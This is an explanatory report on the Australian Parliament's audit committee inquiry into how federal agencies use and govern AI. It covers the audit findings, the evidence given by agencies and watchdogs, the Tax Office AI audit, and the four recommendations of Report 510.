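# The Australian Parliament's audit committee inquiry into public-sector AI, 2024–25

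## How an audit finding led to the inquiry, December 2023 to September 2024

Between September 2024 and March 2025, the Australian Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (JCPAA) examined how federal government bodies use artificial intelligence and govern that use. The inquiry grew out of a few paragraphs in an audit of the government's accounts. The committee received 46 submissions, held two public hearings and presented its conclusions on 3 March 2025 as Report 510, subtitled "Proceed with Caution". It made four recommendations: new questions about AI in the annual census of public servants, a working group to consider mandatory rules across government, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and clearer official definitions of the technology.

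### The committee and the audit office

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (JCPAA) draws its members from both the House of Representatives and the Senate. The Public Accounts and Audit Committee Act 1951 created it as a statutory committee, and it continues from one Parliament to the next. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) reproduces its duties in full. The committee must examine the accounts of federal receipts and spending and every report of the Auditor-General that reaches Parliament, and report to both Houses on anything in them that it thinks Parliament should know. It examines some reports more closely than others. In 2024–25 the Auditor-General tabled 50 reports, and the committee selected 11 for detailed inquiry.

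The committee also decides for itself what to inquire into. Josh Burns, who was chair by the time it published that annual report, called this a "unique ability" under the Act. The committee relied on this power for the AI inquiry because neither House had asked for one.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) supports the Auditor-General, who audits federal bodies and gives Parliament independent assurance about how they operate and account for themselves. According to the *ANAO Annual Report 2023–24*, the office reported that year on 245 audits of financial statements and 10 audits of performance statements, and presented 45 performance audits. Its auditors test records and controls, while the JCPAA does no auditing and relies on submissions, written questions and witnesses.

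Under the 1951 Act, the committee considers the ANAO's draft budget, approves or rejects the minister's proposed Auditor-General, and tells the Auditor-General which audits Parliament regards as priorities. None of these duties authorises it to direct the Auditor-General's activities (section 8(1A)). The committee also cannot order a department to do anything. It makes recommendations, and a 2010 resolution of the House of Representatives set the expectation that the government or the agency will reply within six months. In 2024–25, 97 replies were due, including some overdue from earlier years, and the committee received 55.

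### The audit finding

In December 2023 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published *Audits of the Financial Statements of Australian Government Entities*, its yearly report on the government's consolidated accounts and those of 243 separate bodies, for the year to 30 June 2023. Most of the report covers routine audit matters, such as late annual reports, errors in executive pay and former staff who could still log in. But the auditors also looked at what they called emerging technologies, including AI, machine learning and robotic process automation (software that carries out repetitive clerical steps, such as processing invoices). Thirty-six Commonwealth entities (departments, agencies and other bodies subject to the federal public finance law) told the ANAO that they had adopted some such technology.

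The ANAO's case study reported that 27 entities had adopted AI, for purposes ranging from social media posts to threat detection. The figure of 36 that the committee later repeated is not a count of AI users. Fifteen of the 27 had created no policy to support their use of AI, and one of the 12 with a policy had not considered any external policies or procedures. Fourteen entities used robotic process automation, some of them alongside AI. Four of the 14 had no policy for it, and another four had written one without looking at outside guidance.

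The committee later said that in most cases no supporting policies existed. The case study supports "most" for AI, by 15 to 12, but not for robotic process automation. The ANAO's own summary was broader than the committee's, covering entities that had not created policies or a governance framework, or had not considered external guidance such as Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles.

The ANAO listed the familiar risks of opaque decisions, bias, breaches of security and privacy, and misinformation, but concluded only that missing frameworks "could increase the risk of unintended consequences". Its case study contains no example of an AI system that had gone wrong. The speed of adoption made the finding more forceful. The number of entities using AI went from 27 to 56 in the following year, according to InnovationAus' *AI policies still missing at 20 federal agencies*.

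### Fourteen questions and forty replies

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit was already due to examine the ANAO's report as part of its regular work on the federal accounts. When it opened that inquiry under its then chair, Julian Hill, its *Audit Committee to scrutinise the Commonwealth Financial Statements* listed the lack of governance frameworks for AI and similar technologies first among the likely topics. The first hearing was on 19 April 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Happy Friday* (2024), the hearing program, listed the ANAO first, followed by a session on IT and AI matters.

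Rona Mellor, then acting Auditor-General, led the ANAO's witnesses. According to Brookes's article *Govt AI use to go under the microscope* in the trade publication InnovationAus, she said AI governance frameworks "weren't deeply considered or considered [at all]". She called it an area that people needed to work through.

The committee then asked the ANAO and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes the government's policy on its own use of AI, to help it contact entities that were using the technology, and it sent those entities 14 written questions. According to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Introduction* to Report 510, the committee wanted to know where the AI came from, what the entities had adopted it for, and which rules would keep it effective and limit the risks to the Commonwealth. Forty entities replied, more than the 36 on the ANAO's list, so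 the committee must have contacted entities that weren't on it.

The results appear in *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, the second chapter of the Parliament of Australia's Report 510. Twenty-four of the 40 entities used generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. Three of them used ChatGPT, either alongside or instead of Microsoft Copilot. Seven of the 40 had blocked or restricted public generative AI tools on their networks. Eight had developed some or all of their AI in-house and told the committee they kept the rights to the code. These groups can overlap, since an entity may use Copilot under contract and still bar its staff from the public version of ChatGPT.

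The replies are decent evidence of what each entity's management knew about and was willing to disclose publicly, because the committee published them as submissions. An agency that admits to using ChatGPT very probably does use it. The replies are weak evidence on most other points. The committee had sought out entities that already used AI, so the figure of 24 out of 40 does not indicate the rate across the federal government. It also counts each entity once, regardless of how many of its staff use the tool. A government-wide trial of Copilot ran from January to June 2024, and some of the 24 may have had little more than trial licences to report.

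The figure of seven has a similar problem. It counts the entities that told the committee about a block, and some of the other 33 may have had one and not mentioned it. Management also cannot report what it does not see, such as an employee who pastes a draft into a chatbot on a personal phone. And a reply that a policy exists is no proof that anyone follows it. Finding that out takes an audit. (The ANAO's own figures of 36 and 27 share this weakness, because they too rest on what entities told the auditors.)

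A count of entities also doesn't show how much each one is doing with AI. Brookes's *AI deployed without checks across government* counts projects instead. It reports that an initial survey found more than 75 AI projects, most of them basic or experimental, under way across the federal government before it had consistent governance frameworks.

### What the terms mean

The entities also lacked a shared vocabulary for their answers. The committee noted that there was no whole-of-government glossary of AI terms, and that official frameworks defined those terms in different ways.

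The DTA recommends the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that only follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, including much robotic process automation, does not infer anything and so falls outside the definition. The federal agriculture department has a system that clearly meets it. The system analyses descriptions of imported cargo for signs of a biosecurity risk and passes the results to regulatory officers, who decide what to do.

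The committee used the New South Wales Government's definition of generative AI, a type of AI system that creates new content (text, images, voice, video, code) by learning from patterns in data. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, for instance, trialled ChatGPT to suggest the tasks that belong to each occupation, as part of a review of the official classification of jobs. Government use of generative AI was fairly new. The DTA told the committee that government had traditionally used "narrow" AI, built for a specific task such as finding patterns in large data sets.

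Automated decision-making is a separate idea that overlaps with both. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, uses the term "automated system" for a computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision. Its key feature is applying preset logical rules with no person directly involved at the time. It may or may not contain AI. Robodebt, the unlawful scheme of the late 2010s that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, used none. The SmartGates at Australia's border combine AI with fixed rules. AI matches the traveller's face to the passport, the rules determine whether the traveller may pass, and a human officer reviews anyone the gate does not let through.

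Governance rules that covered only AI would not have applied to Robodebt, and rules that covered only automated decisions would not apply to a public servant who uses Copilot to draft a briefing.

### The first government-wide policy

In August 2024 the DTA issued the first version of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which came into force at the start of September. The DTA has since revised the policy.

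The policy imposed two mandatory requirements, which the Australian National Audit Office, itself subject to the policy, lists in *ANAO's artificial intelligence transparency statement*. Each agency had to nominate accountable officials for its use of AI and publish an AI transparency statement, a public account of how it uses and oversees the technology. The statements were due in February 2025, as the law firm Mallesons noted in *AI governance in government*. Other parts of the policy were advice, such as the DTA's recommendations that all entities train their staff in AI fundamentals and adopt the OECD definition of AI.

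The policy bound non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It only encouraged compliance by corporate entities, which are legally separate, such as the national science agency, CSIRO. It did not apply to Defence or the intelligence agencies. Brookes linked that exclusion to the committee's wish for oversight of its own.

The two requirements were light compared with the problem the ANAO had found. They gave the public a document to read and Parliament an official to question. Neither required an agency to write an internal AI policy, which 15 of the 27 agencies using AI had lacked, or to test a system before relying on it.

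### The committee opens its own inquiry

Linda Burney became chair on 12 August 2024, after Hill left. On 12 September, the committee adopted the inquiry into the use and governance of AI systems by public sector entities, and Burney signed off the committee's report on the 2022–23 financial statements. In the report's closing paragraphs, part of the Parliament of Australia's *Areas of inquiry by the Committee*, the committee said it would hold over the entities' replies on AI for a separate inquiry.

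In Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry commences into public sector AI use*, Burney publicly attributed the inquiry to the problem the ANAO had described, that AI adoption was growing without enough governance to regulate or monitor it. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Terms of Reference* called the inquiry "some important initial oversight", though its brief was wide. The committee invited submissions by 25 October. It did not have to set a reporting date, but Burney's planned retirement at the next election gave the work a practical limit.

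The terms of reference contain seven topics and a catch-all, and they go well past the question of whether agencies have policies:

- **Use:** what entities use AI for now, and what they plan or are likely to use it for.
- **External rules:** whether existing laws, regulations and policies are fit for purpose.
- **Internal control:** whether entities' own governance will ensure ethical and responsible use, and how they assess risks such as bias, discrimination, misuse and loss of privacy.
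- **Visibility:** whether there is an "adequate line of sight" to what AI produces and to the decisions made through it.
- **Capability:** whether the public sector has the skills to adopt AI effectively, and whether reliance on tools from overseas raises problems of sovereignty.

The Senate had already set up a select committee to examine the adoption of AI in Australia more broadly, and that committee reported in November 2024. The JCPAA examined only the public sector, mainly the Australian Public Service, which is the federal civil service.

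## What agencies, watchdogs and the public service union told the committee, October to December 2024

Most of the evidence reached the committee on paper. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit received 46 submissions, one of them confidential, and 11 supplementary submissions answering questions that members had asked in writing or at the hearings. It held the hearings in Canberra and by video link on 15 November and 4 December 2024. Government bodies dominated the first hearing. Witnesses at the second included the Australian Human Rights Commission, the National Archives and the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), which represents federal public servants. Time was short; the program for 15 November gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman 45 minutes and ended at 1.30 pm (Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, 2024).

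### What agencies use AI for

The Department of Home Affairs described some of the most consequential uses of AI in the evidence Parliament published. The department predicts risk in the visa program, looks for illicit goods in international mail and cargo, and uses image analysis software to spot fraudulent documents. At its SmartGates, only a human officer can turn a traveller away, so the automated outcome is always favourable to the traveller.

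The agriculture department's cargo-screening software only flags risks for officers to assess. This protects importers from wrong flags more than it protects farms from missed risks, because officers may have nothing to review when a shipment raises no flag. The Australian Taxation Office builds risk models to find taxpayers who may not be complying with the law. A risk score can influence whose affairs an officer examines, but it doesn't determine what anyone owes. The Department of Finance uses AI for the more routine tasks of helping to take minutes and rewording public documents in an easy-read format.

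Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, described much of this work as "upstream" of the final decision. They wrote for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a federally funded national research centre. As far as they could tell, people still made most final decisions, but their research had found many systems that could technically run without a person. They gave the hypothetical example of software that detects drivers using phones. Officers check its results, but as it becomes more accurate, an agency could drop the check without buying anything new, and even senior officials might not notice.

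Nobody outside government could say how common such systems were. Weatherall and colleagues noted that the DTA had surveyed federal agencies about automated decision-making in 2023 but had not published the findings.

### The Copilot trial and the union's survey

The best-documented use was the government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant that works inside Word, Teams and other office programs. The DTA coordinated the trial from January to June 2024, and AAP's *Govt agencies urged to consider the cost of AI failures* reported that it had 7,500 users. The trial aimed to find out whether agencies could use such a tool safely, how it would benefit them and what hindered wider adoption.

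According to the Parliament of Australia's summary of the evaluation, 69 per cent of survey respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61 per cent agreed that it improved their work. Forty per cent said they could move time to higher-level tasks, and one participant in three used it daily. Respondents were judging their own work, so the DTA called the main finding a "perceived improvement". Seventy-five per cent of those who had three or more forms of training felt confident, compared with 47 per cent of those who had one. Keen users probably seek out more training, which may explain some of that gap.

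The evaluation also found that Copilot could magnify existing weaknesses in data security, presumably because an assistant that searches an agency's files will also find documents that someone left open to the wrong staff. Participants did not know whether freedom of information law applied to AI-generated word-for-word meeting transcripts. The DTA declined to endorse future use of Copilot and left each agency to judge whether it was worth the money.

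The results of the CPSU's survey, which ran from August to October 2024, were less encouraging. It had almost 2,000 respondents, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*. Only 12 per cent used AI for their work, 92 per cent had received no training in using it there, and 16 per cent felt equipped to use it. More than 40 per cent knew of AI in their workplace, according to the CPSU's *Artificial intelligence*. Staff mostly used it on their own initiative rather than as part of an established work process, according to the trade publication IDM's *From the Border to the Sea, Govt. AI Uptake Revealed*.

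These results are consistent with each other and with the committee's earlier finding that 24 of 40 entities used generative AI, which counted agencies rather than staff. The Copilot percentages describe people who had the tool and often some training in it, so they can't be reliably applied to colleagues without it. The union asked a wider group about AI in general, and most of that group did not use it. People with strong views about AI were probably also more likely to respond.

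The two surveys had similar results on time savings. In the CPSU survey, 68 per cent, presumably of those who used AI, said it saved them time, one point below the Copilot figure. The main difference is in training. The DTA had published a module on AI fundamentals but told the committee that it had no plans for role-based courses, although its own evaluation had recommended that agencies offer training specific to their work. The DTA planned to track how many people completed the module, which doesn't measure whether they can use the tools well.

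### Reasons, and the person who gives them

Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that when AI informs a decision affecting a person, the decision-maker must be able to give reasons for it, and that agencies should not use tools that make this impossible. She also wanted agencies to tell people when AI had materially affected a decision about them. The requirement to give reasons can be hard to meet. In its submission, quoted by the Parliament of Australia, the Tax Office acknowledged that people had generally become less able to explain what AI determines as the technology grew more powerful. An officer who investigates a case flagged by AI can still give reasons that don't depend on the flag, but an officer who relies on the score alone cannot.

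The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems* used a 2018 Federal Court case to illustrate a further difficulty in Australian law. A tax official entered information into a program, which generated a letter that appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt. No official reviewed the letter before it was sent. A later decision imposed the interest, and the taxpayer went to court. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because no person had considered whether to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology.

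The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion in a case where a lender had refused a loan because of an automated score from another company. The court treated the score itself as the decision, since a human official made the final decision in form only.

The union's remedy was a rule that the final decision should always rest with a public service employee, but an employee who approves every recommendation would satisfy it. Finlay asked for an "informed" human in the loop, someone who understands the tool's limits and actively questions its results. She was worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine because it seems more efficient and objective than a person. Her standard is better, but an auditor would find it much harder to check, because a signature proves that an official was present but is little evidence of how carefully they examined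 the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, a report on a complaint about a Home Affairs bridging visa, likewise recommended that agencies be prepared to check an automated result when someone raises a serious question about it.

### Errors in large numbers, and the records needed to fix them

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's main worry was that an AI system trained on a misreading of the law could get far more cases wrong, and far more quickly, than an official who misread it. The Ombudsman had seen agencies misapply their own legislation for years, sometimes because the wrong reading was easier to administer. Asked how this had happened, staff at one agency replied that the law was wrong. An agency in that position can't teach AI to apply the law correctly, or check later whether it still does.

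The submission's case study was about Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare. Since at least 2003, it had calculated payment rates by apportioning income in a way that social security law did not permit. The error affected some 108,000 identified debts, and the Ombudsman thought the true number might be higher. The Department of Social Services then decided to correct past decisions only for people who asked for a review. The Ombudsman called this unfair and unreasonable because many affected people may not have known that anything was wrong. The fault was in the legal interpretation, so the case is evidence of the harm that mass errors cause, whatever technology produces them.

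The proposed remedy was for agencies to plan, before adopting a system, how they would find the people affected by a failure, measure the damage and put it right, perhaps by waiving debts in bulk. Sarah Bendall, the acting Ombudsman, repeated the point at the November hearing, AAP reported. Such planning might also discourage some projects, because agencies would have to weigh the potential cost of correction against the promised savings.

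Finding errors also takes continued checking. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that bias can develop in models that keep learning after an agency starts using them, so a test that finds no bias at the start gives only limited assurance. The Human Rights Commission likewise called for repeated audits.

In its evidence, the National Archives asked agencies to document why they chose an AI system, how they evaluated it, what it produced and what data it drew on for each decision. It saw two obstacles. The Archives Act 1983 did not make clear whether AI-generated material counted as a "record", so the Archives wanted Parliament to remove the doubt and add a clearer duty to make and keep records. Agencies also regularly told the Archives that their information management teams lacked resources.

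### Suppliers and hiring tools

An agency can also acquire AI unintentionally. The National Archives pointed out that vendors were adding AI to systems that government already used. Chris Fechner, the DTA's chief executive, described a related problem with Copilot, which Microsoft sells but which relies on an OpenAI model. He said the Commonwealth could see that the two companies had a contract, but not the controls that operated under it. In other cases, a supplier might pass work to another company's AI without the government knowing.

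The Commonwealth Ombudsman's submission cited two freedom of information cases in which people were denied documents because the department did not have them. In Victoria, a person sought a report that an outside company had produced from a behavioural interview tool. In New South Wales, a tribunal upheld a refusal to release the algorithm and source code of a program that calculated rent subsidies. Neither case involved AI, but an agency could easily buy AI on similar terms. The agency would then be unable to give the reasons that Finlay's test requires, even if the supplier understood the system perfectly.

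Home Affairs gave the strictest answer. It told the committee that for some uses, agencies should not rely on outside systems whose full supply chain they cannot verify. It also wanted to monitor data, code and effects from end to end for anything high-risk. Rona Mellor of the ANAO argued that agencies had to hold suppliers to account after signing the contract. The DTA was piloting an assurance framework that covered a system's whole life. CSIRO suggested building and running models in Australia, which would help keep sensitive data in the country, though Australian suppliers can also keep their source code secret.

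The union was most worried about hiring tools. In its survey, 85 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI in recruitment. Twenty per cent said they had been through a public service selection process that used it, and over half of those said they had experienced problems. Rebecca Fawcett, the CPSU's deputy secretary, told the committee that a tool had ruled out Services Australia workers with good records because their applications lacked the words it was searching for, Dudley-Nicholson reported. The union wanted protections to stop AI from filtering out candidates. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal workforce, would allow such tools if an agency could show that the process had selected on merit and had checks for bias.

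The union gave little evidence of how often the tools fail. Applicants can't always know whether a panel used AI, and people who miss out on a job have reasons to blame the process. But the Commission's condition puts the burden of proof on the agency, which will struggle to meet it if it can't examine how a supplier's tool works.

### Robodebt and where rules should attach

Witnesses repeatedly raised Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme, although it used no AI. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. For example, a person might have earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign them $1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in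 which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have been overpaid. The software calculated the average correctly, but the scheme wrongly treated it as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

The software followed fixed steps and inferred nothing, so the DTA's 2024 policy would not have covered it. For the same reason, a much stricter AI law with compulsory testing and outside audits would not have covered it either.

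The witnesses' proposed remedies would have covered Robodebt, as long as they applied to decisions regardless of the software used. A duty to give reasons would have required the agency to explain how it knew what a person had earned each fortnight, which it did not know. An informed official could have asked for payslips before raising the debt. The royal commission on the scheme recommended a body to monitor automated decision-making by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

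Weatherall and colleagues also argued that rules should cover government practices, whatever technology they use. They cited the tool that sorts jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. The original used ordinary statistical analysis, and they understood that its replacement uses machine learning. An AI-only rule would cover only the replacement, though both tools give jobseekers equally opaque scores.

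Rules about decisions would still miss some risks. The Australian Signals Directorate, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned the committee that generative tools may not keep sensitive data private, a risk that arises even when an official is only summarising a confidential document. The evidence therefore supports general duties for any automated decision, along with narrower technical rules for AI. The Attorney-General's Department had begun work on the general duties, opening a public consultation on automated decision-making on 13 November, two days before the first hearing.

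### Guidance or binding rules

The DTA intended its policy to change with the technology, and to strengthen the laws and frameworks agencies already had to follow without duplicating them. There are good reasons for this approach. The same policy had to cover both minute-taking software and visa risk models, in agencies whose preparedness varied widely. The DTA can also revise a policy much faster than Parliament can amend an Act, and AAP reported that Fechner expected a rush of new projects within a short time.

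Agencies could also set stricter limits of their own. Pia Andrews, chief data officer at Home Affairs, said her department had tested generative AI in a controlled environment, and that it "got really weird really quickly" in experiments with more advanced tasks. She said the department would not use it to produce policy documents.

Weatherall and colleagues thought the government was likely to fail in its stated aim of setting an example. They argued that its standards for itself were too numerous, and weaker than both the voluntary ones it had drafted for business and the mandatory rules in comparable countries. Campbell (2025) recounts in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report* that the third chapter of Report 510 took up several of these criticisms. The chapter quoted the centre's complaints that the DTA policy was "extraordinarily limited in what it requires" and that its vocabulary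 did not match the government's other AI frameworks. The researchers wanted one mandatory baseline, covering matters such as testing, risk management and transparency, and a central body with the power to impose and monitor it.

Finlay also wanted binding rules, with an AI commissioner to enforce them. But Eunice Lim, corporate affairs director at the software company Workday, told the committee that the government should concentrate on helping employees retrain, Dudley-Nicholson reported.

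The two camps shared some common ground but disagreed about enforcement. Finlay saw the greatest need for mandatory rules in high-risk fields such as law enforcement and government services, which leaves room for lighter guidance on office tools. The Commonwealth Ombudsman stressed that administrative law already bound agencies, whatever software they used, and suggested urgently reviving the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, to consider the new questions. Both sides could cite later events in support of their views. Region (2026) reported that ADM+S had looked for the transparency statements required by the DTA policy and found none for 30 entities that it thought the policy might cover, though the DTA considered some of those exempt.

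The Ombudsman later found that the federal employment department had gone more than three years without setting up a digital protection framework that an Act required, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The department said it had paused the work to keep it consistent with the wider reform of automated decision-making.

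## The Tax Office audit and the committee's four recommendations, February to March 2025

On 24 February 2025, a week before the committee reported, the ANAO published a performance audit of AI governance at the Australian Taxation Office. It was the first in a planned series of audits on AI, and the ANAO chose the Tax Office because it relies heavily on technology to run the tax and superannuation systems. The audit came too late for either of the inquiry's hearings, but its auditors had examined one agency's records, while the committee had mostly had to rely on agencies' own accounts of how they managed AI.

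### What the auditors found

The auditors examined whether the Tax Office had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. They assessed agency-wide governance, how the office built and deployed models, and how it monitored and reported on them. They read internal documents and emails, met staff and people outside the agency, and walked through systems. They looked most closely at 14 models the office had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, and at the models it uses to assess claims for work-related expenses.

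The audit examined the Tax Office's controls. Caralee McLiesh, the Auditor-General, wrote that the ANAO still had to build the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice. The findings therefore show how well the Tax Office could have caught a bad model, but not how many bad models it had.

The auditors rated the Tax Office "partly effective" on all three parts of the audit. In May 2024 the office had 43 models in production that it had built itself, mostly to assess the risk that a taxpayer's claim breaks the rules. That August, 74 per cent of them, or about 32, had no completed data ethics assessment, although the office's policy required its ethics framework to cover all AI. A panel created in November 2021 to settle difficult ethics questions had not met by April 2024. The auditors found no evidence that anyone kept checking the performance of the 14 newer models after deployment.

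The ANAO made seven recommendations, and the Tax Office agreed to all of them. The most concrete were to complete the missing ethics assessments, name who is accountable for each model, and write procedures for building and testing models. Two others dealt with the office's AI strategy, and the remaining two with record keeping and the risk of data misuse. Some of this work was already late. The office had expected to finish an AI policy in 2024 and now expected to finish it by December 2025.

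### The Tax Office's own account

The Tax Office had told the inquiry that it had "significant experience using AI safely and responsibly", according to the Parliament of Australia. It did have the experience, but its confidence about safety is harder to reconcile with an internal review from April 2024, which found that its framework for AI was less mature than its frameworks for data, analytics and automation.

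The office also says that a human always makes the decisions that affect taxpayers, and the ANAO reported that none of the 43 models makes a fully automated decision. However, thirteen models take some automated action. Eleven send "nudge" messages, and seven select cases for compliance action. Being selected for a compliance check also affects a taxpayer, so the office's assurance is true only if "decision" means the last step.

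The auditors also had trouble getting a full list of the office's AI. On 16 September 2024 the Tax Office told them that it used no AI beyond its own models, eight approved public generative AI tools, and a few others such as the virtual assistant on its website. In October it told the committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016, to identify people and organisations of interest and the links between them. It had since retired those models, so it may have been right to leave them off the September list. But in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software with built-in AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data, which it had not listed in September.

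The ANAO's explanation, that nobody at the Tax Office kept a central inventory, seems more likely than concealment, since the office volunteered the document project to a parliamentary committee that publishes its evidence. The other 39 replies the committee received came from agencies that no one had audited in this way.

### More policies, and more agencies without one

The ANAO also had new figures for the government as a whole. Of the 56 entities that had reported adopting AI by 30 June 2024, 36 had an internal policy on using it, and 15 had one on assurance, which covers how an agency checks that its AI works as it should. (The match with the previous year's 36 users of emerging technology is a coincidence.)

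The share of agencies using AI that had a policy for it rose from 44 to 64 per cent over the year. The number of agencies using AI without a policy also rose, from 15 to 20, because so many had started using it. Agencies with a policy do not always follow it, and the Tax Office neglected its own ethics framework.

### The argument of Report 510

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit presented its 73-page report on 3 March 2025 and announced it the next day, so some accounts give the date as 4 March. Campbell gives February. The outline in the report's introduction lists four chapters, the last containing the committee's own views, but no dissenting report or additional comments.

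In the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword*, Linda Burney described the central worry, a "very grave concern" that unless the government put effective and coordinated governance in place now, AI would outpace its ability to do so "in the very near future". The trade news service MLex (2025) centred its summary on this warning.

The ANAO's figures support part of the argument, since the number of agencies using AI doubled in a year while rules lagged behind. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the government would soon lose its chance to catch up. The Tax Office's problems had little to do with new technology, since all 43 of its models were narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and the ethics framework already applied to them. The office told the auditors that competing priorities and limited resources had slowed its work on gaps in data governance. Enforcement might have helped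 with that, but making rules faster would not have helped much.

According to iTnews' *Gov needs to run an AI use census*, the committee also warned against using AI for decisions that directly affect people's lives, such as those on welfare benefits, criminal justice or immigration. It cited bias, false positives and decisions that do not meet the requirements of administrative law. It added that AI systems "are currently not accountable to the Australian people" and opposed AI surveillance in the public service or elsewhere.

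These warnings were stronger than the recommendations that followed. Home Affairs was already predicting risk in the visa program, so a ban on AI in immigration decisions might have meant switching off existing systems. The committee instead asked for "clear thresholds" for AI's part in decisions and left others to set them.

### Questions in the staff census

The first recommendation asks the Australian Public Service Commission to add questions about AI and other emerging technologies to its annual census of public servants, as soon as possible and in consultation with the DTA. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* sets out what the questions should cover:

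- the types of technology staff use and where it comes from
- the tasks they use it for, and its effect on specific decisions
- the training they have had and how confident they feel
- how they control and manage what the technology produces
- how well they understand the risks, including bias

There are good reasons for this. Nobody had a clear picture of AI use across the public service. The census had more than 140,000 responses in 2024, according to iTnews, far more than the union's survey. Asking the same questions every year would also show whether training was catching up with use. iTnews thought the answers could reveal undocumented or "shadow" use, which agencies' transparency statements did not, because most had so far been vague.

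But employees can only report the AI they recognise. An officer who receives a risk rating may not know whether machine learning or a fixed rule produced it, and a model that messages taxpayers automatically may have no daily user to ask. The results would also count people rather than AI systems, so 500 employees of a department who say they use a chatbot could be using one approved product or 20 unapproved ones.

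A register of systems would fill much of this gap. The ANAO advised every agency to consider a central inventory, which could record each system's type, purpose, cost, risks, performance and role in decisions. Agencies were already supposed to keep a register under a national framework that the federal, state and territory governments released in June 2024. The Tax Office's list of 43 models gave little more than their names, groupings and run times. The law firm Mallesons put central visibility of AI use first in its advice to other agencies on what to learn from the audit.

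Chris O'Connor, co-founder of AtomEthics, a startup that helps businesses use AI ethically, called for an inventory of AI models across government as the practical first step. None of the committee's four recommendations includes one. "We have no idea how many models are in use right now," O'Connor said in SmartCompany's *Why Weak AI Oversight in Government Could Spell Trouble for SMEs* (2025). AtomEthics might profit from stricter rules, but the Auditor-General does not, and the audit supported a similar conclusion. O'Connor was less worried about Copilot than about in-house models that use vast sets of citizens' data to speed up compliance work, a description that fits much of what the Tax Office runs.

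### A working group to consider binding rules

The second recommendation is the broadest. It asks the government to convene a whole-of-government working group within 12 months to consider:

- a standalone law on AI and other emerging technologies
- changes to the Archives Act, on the National Archives' advice
- mandatory rules for AI across the Commonwealth public sector
- a ban on using AI for surveillance of public sector staff, and clear thresholds for AI's involvement in decisions
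- a standard glossary
- a training framework that is mandatory for all Commonwealth entities
- who should enforce any new rules, and how
- closer cooperation with international partners

This recommendation has the most evidence behind it. The Human Rights Commissioner and the ADM+S researchers had both asked for binding rules, and the union's survey had found that few staff had any training. Campbell noted that the committee's report also took up two other ADM+S criticisms: that Australia's AI Ethics Principles predated the wide use of generative AI and no one had reviewed them as of September 2024, and that existing arrangements did not allow for effective investigation and enforcement.

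The proposed training framework would cover all entities, whereas the DTA's 2024 policy bound only some of them and recommended training without requiring it. Thresholds could matter even more, depending on where the group set them. A rule against fully automated decisions would affect none of the Tax Office's 43 models, while a rule requiring a person to approve every automated action would affect 13.

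Yet the government could fully carry out the recommendation without changing anything. It has 12 months to convene the group, but the group has no deadline to finish, publish its conclusions or make a rule. O'Connor told SmartCompany that a year already seemed "a very long time" given the committee's grave concerns. The wording is also inconsistent, since the statement that mandatory requirements "must" rule out surveillance of staff appears in a list of things for the group to consider.

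The surveillance ban needed more work. The report's chapter on risks does not cover staff monitoring, and iTnews pointed out that the committee had not defined surveillance, so the term could cover anything from productivity software to security cameras. A loosely worded ban might stop an agency from using AI to detect an employee's account copying thousands of tax files.

The committee widened the job further by asking for frameworks that effectively mitigate many risks, including foreign interference, electoral interference, online harm, cybercrime and breaches of copyright. Most of these go well beyond how a department uses AI. A group that must deal with copyright and election interference could easily take years to reach the more routine question of who checks a risk model.

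### A parliamentary committee with power to approve

The third recommendation is to create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies by Act of Parliament. Parliament had been examining AI piecemeal. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit counted four other relevant federal inquiries, on education, the wider economy, the intelligence agencies and workplaces, all of which had reported since August 2024. A permanent committee could build expertise and follow up on what agencies promised. Under the proposal, it would also report to Parliament every year on AI use across the federal government, which would be hard without something like the missing inventory.

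So far this resembles the JCPAA's own role, but the other proposed powers go much further. Every bill on the use of these technologies would go to the new committee automatically. Its approval would also be needed for any "legislative rules" about them, any Commonwealth rules or guidelines on their use in the public sector, and any statutory appointments directly related to them. The power over appointments has a precedent, since the JCPAA can reject a proposed Auditor-General, but the JCPAA's Act gives it no comparable say over the rules departments write for themselves.

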